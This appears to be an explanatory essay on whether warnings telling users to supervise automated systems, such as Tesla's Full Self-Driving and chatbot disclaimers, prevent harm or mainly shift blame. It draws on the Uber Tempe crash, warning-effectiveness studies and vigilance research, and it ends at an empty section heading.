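# Warnings to supervise AI systems: when they make users safer and when they only shift the blame

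## What a supervision warning is and the two jobs it does

A supervision warning is a seller's instruction to the user to watch, check or be ready to correct an automated system. Carmakers print such warnings in owner's manuals, and chatbot companies put them next to the box where the user types. The wording is usually short and clear, but that doesn't settle whether the user can do what it demands or who is to blame when the user fails.

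Tesla's 2026 marketing to older drivers is an example. In July the company posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old who runs errands and visits her family in a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, software that changes lanes and makes turns. In March it reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying the software in a Cybertruck, with the comment that it "can give you back your freedom". But Tesla still requires a driver to monitor the road, as Osmonbekov pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (2026), and it added the word "Supervised" only after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. On its support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells buyers that the features do not replace them as the driver and adds, "Do not become complacent." In the owner's manual section *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*,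 it requires "a fully attentive driver who is ready to take immediate action at all times".

The people in the videos may be the least able to meet that demand. Brian White, an injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, argued that slow reactions, poor sight or memory trouble give someone a reason to want such a car but also make them a poor backup for it. White earns a living from crash cases, but his argument holds regardless of that interest. Landymore (2026) reports in *Elderly People Who Can't Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas* that Tesla's North American account also endorsed a video in which a 71-year-old owner says his eyes are "getting bad".

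An instruction like Tesla's can do two jobs. It can prevent harm by getting the driver to watch the road and brake when the car fails to. It can also shift blame to the driver after harm occurs, because the seller can cite the instruction and argue that the driver took on a duty and broke it.

These jobs have different requirements. To prevent a crash, the driver has to notice the warning, understand it, remember it months later, be physically able to follow it, and act within the seconds the road allows. To move blame, it may be enough that the seller printed the words and can show that the driver tapped past them. So a warning can shift blame without preventing any crashes. A liability shield is a warning whose main effect is to move legal or moral blame from seller to user. The term describes the effect, not the motive, and an engineer can write such a warning in good faith. Warnings don't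 always shift blame as the seller hopes. In 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million after finding its more basic system, Autopilot, partly responsible for a fatal crash.

Assigning blame can plausibly prevent lapses that people are able to avoid, since a driver who expects to be liable has a reason to watch the road. It does nothing for failing eyesight, and probably little against the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch.

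### Monitoring and checking

How much a warning can achieve depends heavily on whether it requires the user to monitor a system or check its work. Monitoring means continuously watching a running system for rare failures, at a pace the system sets. Checking means examining a finished output or a proposed action at the user's own pace.

FSD Supervised is a form of Level 2 driver assistance. The system steers and controls speed, while the human must monitor it by watching the road at all times. Chatbot users need to check answers instead, since an answer stays on the screen until the user does something with it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files or using websites, can require either. When an agent stops at an approval prompt, which requests the user's permission before the agent acts, the user can check the proposed step. A user who lets the agent run and watches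 the steps scroll past is monitoring.

The main difference is how much time the person has. Someone who doubts a chatbot's figure for a drug dose can look it up in a reference book or ask a pharmacist tomorrow, and the error will still be there to find. A driver has only as long as the situation on the road allows, usually after a long stretch in which nothing went wrong. Checking can fail too, especially with silent errors, which give no visible sign and can be found only by a substantive check. But a careful user can generally take longer and check more thoroughly, which a driver can't do when a hazard is two seconds away.

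### Design, guard, warn

Safety engineers rank warnings low. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) describes the usual order of preference. The manufacturer should first look for a different design that eliminates or reduces the hazard. If no such design is feasible, it should guard against the hazard by preventing contact between it and the user. Warnings come third. This order applies loosely to a Level 2 car. A design measure would be braking that works for pedestrians without the driver's help, a guard would be a camera system that slows the car when the driver looks away, and the warning is the sentence in the manual.

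The order exists because people can remove guards and ignore warnings, as In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"* puts it. A safer design works whether or not the user cooperates, and each step down the list relies more on the user's behavior. Warnings also work least well when the user perceives no risk, according to the human-factors consultancy Visual Expert. Drivers are likely to perceive no risk after their car has driven itself smoothly for six months.

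The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 makes this preference a duty for machinery manufacturers. The text that Certifico reproduces requires them to apply these principles "in the order given" and to inform users of the risks that remain. In American lawsuits, plaintiffs' experts cite the order to argue that a manufacturer chose a less effective measure. In Compliance Magazine calls the concept simplistic. That is partly fair, because a ranking of measures does not establish that a better design existed for the product in question, and someone still has to show that one did.

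### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails under human supervision, blame tends to fall on the nearest human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs responsibility for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

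One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot could no longer work. The pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers watching automated systems fly, then pulled the aircraft into a stall. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American news coverage led with the pilots. Elish traces part of this focus on the pilots to the rules for certifying autopilots, which count an autopilot as working correctly so long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having malfunctioned.

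A supervision warning can work the same way. Once the seller has specified that the driver will catch every failure, any failure that nobody catches is by definition the driver's failure, even if the specification was unrealistic.

Elish does not claim this always happens. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, apart from patients' reports of pain, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. Elish is also writing about how the public perceives fault rather than about legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence formal judgments.

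### The Tempe crash

Elish opens with a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, a test operator working for Uber, sat behind the wheel. The duty to supervise came from an employer rather than a seller, but the task was purely to monitor the system.

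The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and does not assign legal fault. Uber's operators had to watch both the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to log unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

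Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone streamed a television show throughout this trip, and she spent nearly a third of the time looking down toward it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid or soften the crash. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

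The findings about Uber fill more of the report:

- The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path.
- When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, the software held back braking for a second, partly so that the operator could take control. Uber had also ruled out emergency braking that would only soften a crash.
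- Uber had disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests because of possible radar interference. In Volvo's simulations that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.
- About five months earlier Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.
- Supervisors rarely reviewed the footage from the cameras that faced the operators. The reviews they did make had caught 18 people breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at footage of Vasquez.

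The investigators wrote that research consistently shows "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures. They called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it has usually worked. The board nonetheless voted 3-0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and precautions against complacency as contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organization that had not made safety its top priority, as Insurance Journal reported in *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

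Prosecutors pursued only Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before and passed the case to a neighboring county, where the county attorney, Polk (2019), concluded in a one-page letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The case went back, and in September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only", the prosecutor told the judge. Uber did settle quickly with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

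The case fits Elish's concept only in part. Criminal blame was concentrated on Vasquez, although her employer had made the failure more likely and had removed the means of catching it. But she deserved some of the blame. Unlike the Air France pilots, who were overwhelmed, she broke a rule she knew, and an attentive person in her seat could probably have prevented the death.

The case also shows the limits of instructions. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, a camera facing her and the threat of dismissal for using a phone. One case cannot establish a failure rate, but a line in an owner's manual seems unlikely to do better with an untrained customer. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it expanded its training, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, let its own system brake to soften a crash, put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that sent an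 alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. All of these measures except the training rank above a warning in the engineers' order.

### When a warning is the sensible measure

Often, though, a warning is the best anyone can do. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, the danger is obvious, and the cook controls the blade. Laughery and Wogalter accept that safer designs and guards are not always feasible, which is why the hierarchy includes warnings. Some warnings about AI are justified for the same reason. A chatbot company cannot know whether a user wants a poem or a drug dosage, and no available design removes every error. The user knows the stakes and has time to check, so a line advising people to check important information gives the task to the person best placed to do it.

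NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) profiles Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old in the mountains near Denver who bought her Tesla after a serious crash convinced her that her abilities were slipping. Her realistic alternatives are to drive herself or to lose much of her mobility, and she thinks the car drives more safely than she would. Tesla advertises seven times fewer collisions with the software engaged, but Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told NPR that the company releases too little data for outsiders to verify its safety claims. If Tesla is right, Spalding may well be safer with a system she supervises badly than with no system. That would be a good argument for selling her the software, but it would not show that the warning protects her. The benefit would come from the car's driving, and the warning would still make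 her responsible for the emergencies she is least equipped to handle.

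## Whether users notice, understand and follow warnings

Researchers usually use the communication–human information processing model, or C-HIP, to describe the stages between a printed warning and a safe act. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a message that goes from a source through a channel to a receiver, who must notice it, understand it, believe it, feel that complying is worth the effort, and act. Tesla, for example, demands that drivers stay fully attentive. To comply, a driver must believe that a car that drove well all month could fail today, and feel that watching it is worth the tedium.

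According to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001), any of these stages can be a bottleneck that stops the process. Losses also compound across stages. If 80 percent of the people who reach each of the five stages get past it, about 33 percent end up complying. If only 30 percent get past one of those stages, compliance drops to about 12 percent. For 80 percent of users to comply, about 96 percent would have to get past each stage. These figures are illustrative, but by this arithmetic a seller could fix the wording completely and still lose most users at other stages.

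People don't always need to go through every stage to follow a warning. In *The effects of warnings and an educational brochure*, Visschers, Ruiter and Kools observed people at computers and found that an on-screen warning about posture got them to correct their position more often than a brochure did. The questionnaires suggested that the warning worked by drawing attention, and that people might not have needed new knowledge, attitudes or motivation. So a prompt at the right moment can apparently let people skip some stages in a way that a manual read months earlier can't.

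### Unread terms and product labels

Most people skip or barely read long documents. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Some 74 percent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick-join option. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which an average adult would need 15 to 17 minutes to read. Participants spent 51 seconds on them on average, enough to read about a twentieth of the text, and 93 percent agreed to them. Some 98 percent missed the clauses about sharing data with the National Security Agency and employers and about giving up a first-born child as payment. In a later study by the same researchers, 77.6 percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it, according to YFile, York University's news site.

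The survey participants had little at stake, and someone buying a car may read more carefully. Still, a tap on "I agree" is very poor evidence that anyone read the words, though it is decent evidence that they appeared on a screen. Many American courts nonetheless presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning.

Short labels on products do better. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) pooled 243 effect sizes from 66 articles and calculated an average correlation for each stage, where 0 means the labels made no difference. For labels that urge people to cut down or quit, the correlation fell from .32 for attention to .18 for behavior, roughly as the stage model predicts. For labels about using a product safely, the correlation for behavior was .39, higher than for attention, comprehension, recall or judgment.

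A supervision warning is an instruction about safe use, so this correlation of .39 is probably the most encouraging result for it in the research on labels. But it leaves about 85 percent of the variation in behavior unexplained. Many safe-use instructions also require only one act, such as putting on gloves or opening a window, while a driver told to keep watching the road has to comply for the whole drive.

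### Browser warnings that people heeded

By the early 2010s, many security experts had given up on warning computer users. Laboratory studies gave them some reason. In a 2006 study, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked past a browser's warning, and only one could later tell the researchers what it said.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to browser warnings on their own computers. It used data that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users, covering 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. Malware warnings appeared when a site might infect the computer, phishing warnings when it might trick people into giving up passwords, and certificate warnings when the browser could not verify the site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked past.

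| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The data come from volunteers, and Akhawe and Felt could not tell why anyone clicked. Some users who clicked through may have known the alarm was false. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore every warning. They also come from real browsing, whereas over 40 percent of participants in one earlier lab study said the lab setting had influenced them to click through.

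The warnings probably succeeded because all six filled the page and made users decide before going on. In a lab experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, researchers sent fake shopping emails to 60 people. None of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning gave their details to a fake site, compared with 45 percent of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and 90 percent of those who saw its passive one.

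Timing also helped, since the browser warned people just before they entered the dangerous site. Wogalter and colleagues advise placing a warning close to the hazard in time and space, and they cite an experiment in which 98 percent of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were using.

The malware and phishing warnings were also almost always right, while certificate warnings often came from a badly configured but harmless server. Obeying a warning was easy because one click took the user away from the danger, and they had nothing more to do.

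Making warnings more tedious to bypass seems to have mattered less. Chrome's designers added a second click to malware and phishing warnings to deter users, but Chrome users still bypassed them more often than Firefox users, who needed only one click. Links to further explanation had almost no effect, since Chrome users opened them in only 1.6 percent of certificate warnings.

Design mattered, though the field data don't show how much each feature contributed. Part of the 37-point gap between the certificate warnings may exist because Chrome didn't let users bypass warnings on some important sites, which removed those cases from its figures. Google later redesigned the Chrome warning with visual cues that favored the safe choice, and the share of users who followed it rose from 37 to 62 percent. According to *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020), browser warnings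 improved so much because researchers spent more than a decade testing different designs.

The same data contain signs of habituation, the weakening of people's response to a signal they see repeatedly. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56 percent of its certificate warnings, and users clicked past it 81.8 percent of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6 percent, and users clicked past those warnings 57.4 percent of the time. Users also dismissed the most common error faster. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

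Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The 2017 analysis of product labels found a weak positive link between exposure and effect (r = .12). A repeated warning may lose its effect mainly when it is repeatedly irrelevant. The usual advice, which *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) repeats, is not to warn people in harmless situations. AI agents that ask for approval at every step have the same problem.

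### Disclaimers on AI answers

The permanent warning beneath a chatbot's text box has almost none of the features that helped the browser warnings. It doesn't interrupt users, and it appears whether an answer is right or wrong. Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning contain a signal word such as "caution", the specific hazard, the consequences, and explicit directions for avoiding them. "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." has no signal word or consequences, and users must work out which information to check and how.

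Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested that exact warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Students randomly assigned to also see the warning, prominently displayed, changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for the rest.

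The title overstates this result. The confidence interval runs from roughly halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them. The researchers also wrote cases that fit both diagnoses, so neither answer was wrong. And most students ignored ChatGPT with or without the warning, which left little reliance to reduce. The trial found no effect on how often people take advice from a chatbot they already distrust, but it can't show whether the warning helps trusting users catch errors.

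In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report a more favorable result. They gave 400 online workers two hard questions from the law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars from photographs. The participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had selected to be right or wrong, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. A second group saw the words the model had been uncertain about highlighted in red or pink. A third group saw reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out the conclusion themselves.

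On the law school questions, the reminder was the only measure that significantly improved appropriate reliance, which means following good advice more readily than bad. Highlighting and friction both made people more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. These groups also seemed to reject more good advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. Answering with friction also took people longer. No measure improved appropriate reliance on the bean jars, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

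In at least one study, then, a disclaimer worked better than cleverer designs. But the median participant finished in under ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder that follows every answer. The disclaimer was also part of each answer, which probably made it harder to overlook than a line at the edge of the screen.

Marking uncertainty on a specific answer may work better than a general warning, because it tells people where to look. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions using AI answers that were wrong half the time. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

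None of the marks made people significantly more accurate, and some backfired. Shading on words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. With scores on reasoning steps, people clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, down from 56 percent, and searched the web on 25 percent, down from 34 percent. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The scores would be a poor substitute, because models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers, and a low probability for a word can mean that the probability was split between synonyms.

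Other experiments have had better results. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing AI answers to their evidence, cites one recent lab study in which uncertainty cues reduced overreliance and another in which highlighting helped users catch errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the response listed its sources.

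In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They think providing sources works better because it makes answers easier to check. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail also look promising, though few studies have tested them. They treat skepticism, checking and reliance on the answer separately because one can change without the others. In one experiment they cite, an intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

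A disclaimer might even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some people read it as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. This is weak evidence, from a high school student's survey of 52 people. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.26 from those who saw a banner at the top, which suggests that people can't reliably report how a disclaimer affects them.

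In the experiments by Kıyak and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues, everyone also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which most chatbots don't require. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and use it to counter overreliance. Ordinary users often ask the chatbot first, so they may have no answer of their own to defend.

### Knowledge, choices and attention

Warnings can change what people know. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* reports that, in a pooled analysis of experiments, the warnings made people see vaping as more harmful and more addictive. A chatbot disclaimer could likewise teach a new user that fluent answers may be false.

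But even trained users can miss AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases with ChatGPT available. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than the others. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians, even though it was far more thorough than a one-line disclaimer.

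Warnings can also change a single choice, as they did for millions of browser users. Checking an important chatbot answer is also a single choice, so a specific warning next to a doubtful drug dose could plausibly prompt users to check it. This would depend on the system's ability to detect its own doubtful answers, and errors it missed could still reach users without a warning.

A warning can't increase people's capacity to pay attention. The C-HIP model ends with behavior and assumes that a motivated person can comply. That assumption is safe for leaving a website, but not for watching a road for an hour while almost nothing happens.

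## Why attention fails when a system rarely errs

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had an obvious reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. The experiments he published in 1948 started laboratory research on vigilance, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book about tank crews and similar teams.

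In Mackworth's Clock Test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in regular steps, and had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly. In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This casts doubt on supervision warnings such as Tesla's "Do not become complacent", which is an urging of that kind. Laziness is an unlikely explanation for the decline, since rats and jumping spiders show it too.

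But the decline is moderate. Klein and Feltmate reproduce results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to just above 50 percent, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Because people missed about 15 to 30 percent of signals even at the start, a seller who relies on the user to catch failures should worry about the starting level as well as the drop.

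People miss more signals when the signals are weak, last less than about four seconds, or could appear anywhere or at any time. They also miss more when harmless events come in quick succession or when they have lost sleep. In one simulated radar task, detections fell from 100 percent to 70 percent as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours.

Rare signals and a passive role matter most when people supervise automation. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and McWilliams and Ward (2021) add in *Underload on the Road* that attention is more likely to decline when a task demands little and seldom requires action. They cite an analysis of a partially automated car whose drivers had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is once every two and a half to four hours, roughly a hundred times less often than the signals in the laboratory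 results above. Those results may therefore overstate how well people supervise automation.

### How a careful watcher can miss most failures

Someone supervising a system can miss a failure because it looked just like normal operation, or because they noticed something odd but decided it wasn't worth acting on. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two causes.

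Suppose that each case the watcher looks at, whether a moment on the road or a finished answer, provides some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Call this amount x. Evidence is noisy, so x varies. When the system is working, x follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When the system is failing, x follows the same curve centered on a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). This distance is the watcher's sensitivity, and a large d′ means that failures look clearly different from normal operation. The watcher acts whenever x is above a threshold k, the criterion. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

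- the hit rate, or the share of failures the watcher catches, is 1 − Φ(k − d′)
- the false alarm rate, or the share of normal cases in which the watcher acts for nothing, is 1 − Φ(k)

Raising k lowers both rates. The best place for it depends on how common failures are and how much each kind of mistake costs. A watcher who wants to minimize the expected cost should act only when ignoring the evidence would cost more on average than acting on it, which gives

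k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the odds against a failure multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss.

For example, a watcher with a d′ of 2 is fairly good and could classify 84 percent of cases correctly if half of them were failures. Now suppose that the system fails in 1 of 100 cases, so the odds against a failure are 99 to 1. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 99 and the best criterion is about 3.3, at which the watcher catches only about 10 percent of failures. If the same watcher supervises the same system but a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 and the best criterion is 1, at which the watcher catches about 84 percent.

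The table adds two variations, all with a d′ of 2. The numbers are illustrative.

| How often the system fails | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Share of failures caught | False alarms per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 3.3 | 10% | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 times | 2.1 | 46% | 180 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 times | 1.0 | 84% | 1,570 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 times | 3.3 | 10% | 5 |

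The second row could describe a user who bears only part of the loss. Suppose a miss does 99 units of damage, and the user bears a ninth of it. The user does best by catching 46 percent of failures, even though catching 84 percent would be better for everyone combined. A consultant who pastes a chatbot's figure into a client's report may be in this position, and so may a driver whose car endangers pedestrians more than the people inside it.

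Probably the best argument for making users liable is that having to pay for harm to others gives them a reason to act on weaker evidence. But catching 84 percent of errors instead of 46 percent takes about 1,400 more false alarms per 10,000 cases. Each false alarm means braking or checking a reference book needlessly, and a user who put up with all of them would lose much of the benefit of the product.

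In the last row, failures are a hundred times rarer and the costs stay the same, but the watcher's best hit rate falls from 84 percent to about 10 percent. The better system is still safer overall, though uncaught failures fall only about 18-fold, from about 16 to 0.9 per 10,000 cases. A seller who makes the system more reliable can't assume that users will go on catching the same share of the remaining failures.

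Real people are less precise than this, but they adjust in the same direction. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When larger disks were more common, people reported more of them and raised more false alarms. In 1978, Craig reanalyzed 30 published studies and concluded that people often expect too many signals at first, then become stricter about what they report as they learn how rare signals are. Part of the vigilance decrement may therefore be people correcting their expectations.

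A watcher who loses sensitivity is as willing to act as before but less able to tell failures from normal operation. If d′ drops from 2 to 1 while the criterion stays at 1, the hit rate falls from 84 to 50 percent and the false alarm rate stays at 16 percent. Higher stakes could make this person act more often, but false alarms would also increase.

For more than 60 years, researchers have argued about whether people miss more signals over time because they become worse at telling signals from noise (a loss of sensitivity) or because they need more evidence before they report one (a stricter criterion). In 1977 Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, found that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline in detections and frequently all of it. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast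 majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks produce almost no false alarms from the start. When people become stricter in such a task, their false alarms can hardly fall, so the standard measures can show a loss of sensitivity when only the criterion has changed.

In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a method that avoids some of these problems, comparing responses to signals of different strengths early and late in the task. They found a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, but also more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. Other researchers applied the method to a larger dataset and found evidence of lapses but not of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some reported losses of sensitivity are artifacts but that rejecting all of them would go too far. The reason people miss signals affects what liability can achieve. Liability may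 persuade a hesitant driver to brake on a weaker suspicion, but it is much less likely to stop a lapse that the driver doesn't notice.

### Exhausted, bored or thinking about something else

Signal detection theory describes how performance changes without explaining why. Overload theorists think watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which people can't replenish while they keep watching. Underload theorists think the task is so monotonous that people become less alert and start responding mindlessly. A related explanation is that people's minds wander to their own thoughts, perhaps to ward off boredom.

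Watching for rare events seems to be hard work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes studies in which people rated it near the top of a standard workload scale, generally above mental arithmetic. In one experiment a three-hour watch raised stress hormones, and in another self-rated fatigue rose by 120 percent in 40 minutes. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, early underload theories had trouble explaining why a supposedly undemanding task left people so tired and stressed, although later theories of mind-wandering can accommodate it.

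Overload theories predict that harder tasks make the decline in attention worse, while underload theories predict that easier tasks do. Experimenters have found evidence for both, according to *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a study of electrical brain stimulation. In support of overload, *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reports that accuracy falls faster when people have to hold locations in memory while they watch. In support of underload, people who describe themselves as more mindless do worse when targets are rare.

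More basically, nobody has agreed on what the depleted resource is. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, point out that the brain uses nearly the same amount of energy during a task as at rest. They also cite an experiment in which rewards for good performance made people more vigilant and kept them engaged for longer. If people had run out of the resource, a reward shouldn't have restored it, though they may have been holding some effort in reserve. The result fits better with the opportunity-cost account, in which people shift their attention when something else seems more worthwhile.

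Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to compare these explanations directly. In two experiments, 123 people spent about 12 minutes following a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to some signals and ignoring others. A decline in performance would suggest overload if the signals came quickly and underload if they came slowly. If people improved at one task while getting worse at the other, they were probably moving their attention to wherever it seemed most useful. Performance declined at different times on different measures, especially at the faster pace, and Rann and Almor concluded that all three explanations had some support.

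Klein and Feltmate also doubt that a single explanation will ever cover all failures of attention. Without one, it is difficult to design a remedy, since extra activity might rouse a bored supervisor but burden an exhausted one. A warning is most likely to work if the opportunity-cost account is right, because it could persuade users that the stakes are high enough to justify the effort. But each uneventful trip would weaken that belief.

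### Complacency when there is something else to do

Automation complacency also makes people miss failures, but it depends more on what else they are doing. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of its effects on performance. In four 30-minute flight simulator sessions, 40 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

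After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. So the participants who missed failures could probably have seen them, but had apparently stopped looking often enough because they also had to attend to steering and fuel and saw no reason to keep checking the routine.

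The experiment suggests that people are less alert when a system's reliability stays constant, which is a problem because most buyers want consistency. It doesn't show that people always watch a better system less, because it mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose system was always poor.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output over other evidence, even when the output is wrong. *Vigilance and Target Detection* does cite considerable evidence that people detect more signals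 after training that cues them to targets or tells them how they did, but a warning label provides neither cues nor feedback.

The single-task result is encouraging only if drivers do nothing but supervise, and people find other things to do, as Vasquez did in Tempe. A driver with an empty road ahead and a phone within reach has a second task available, even if the manual forbids it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

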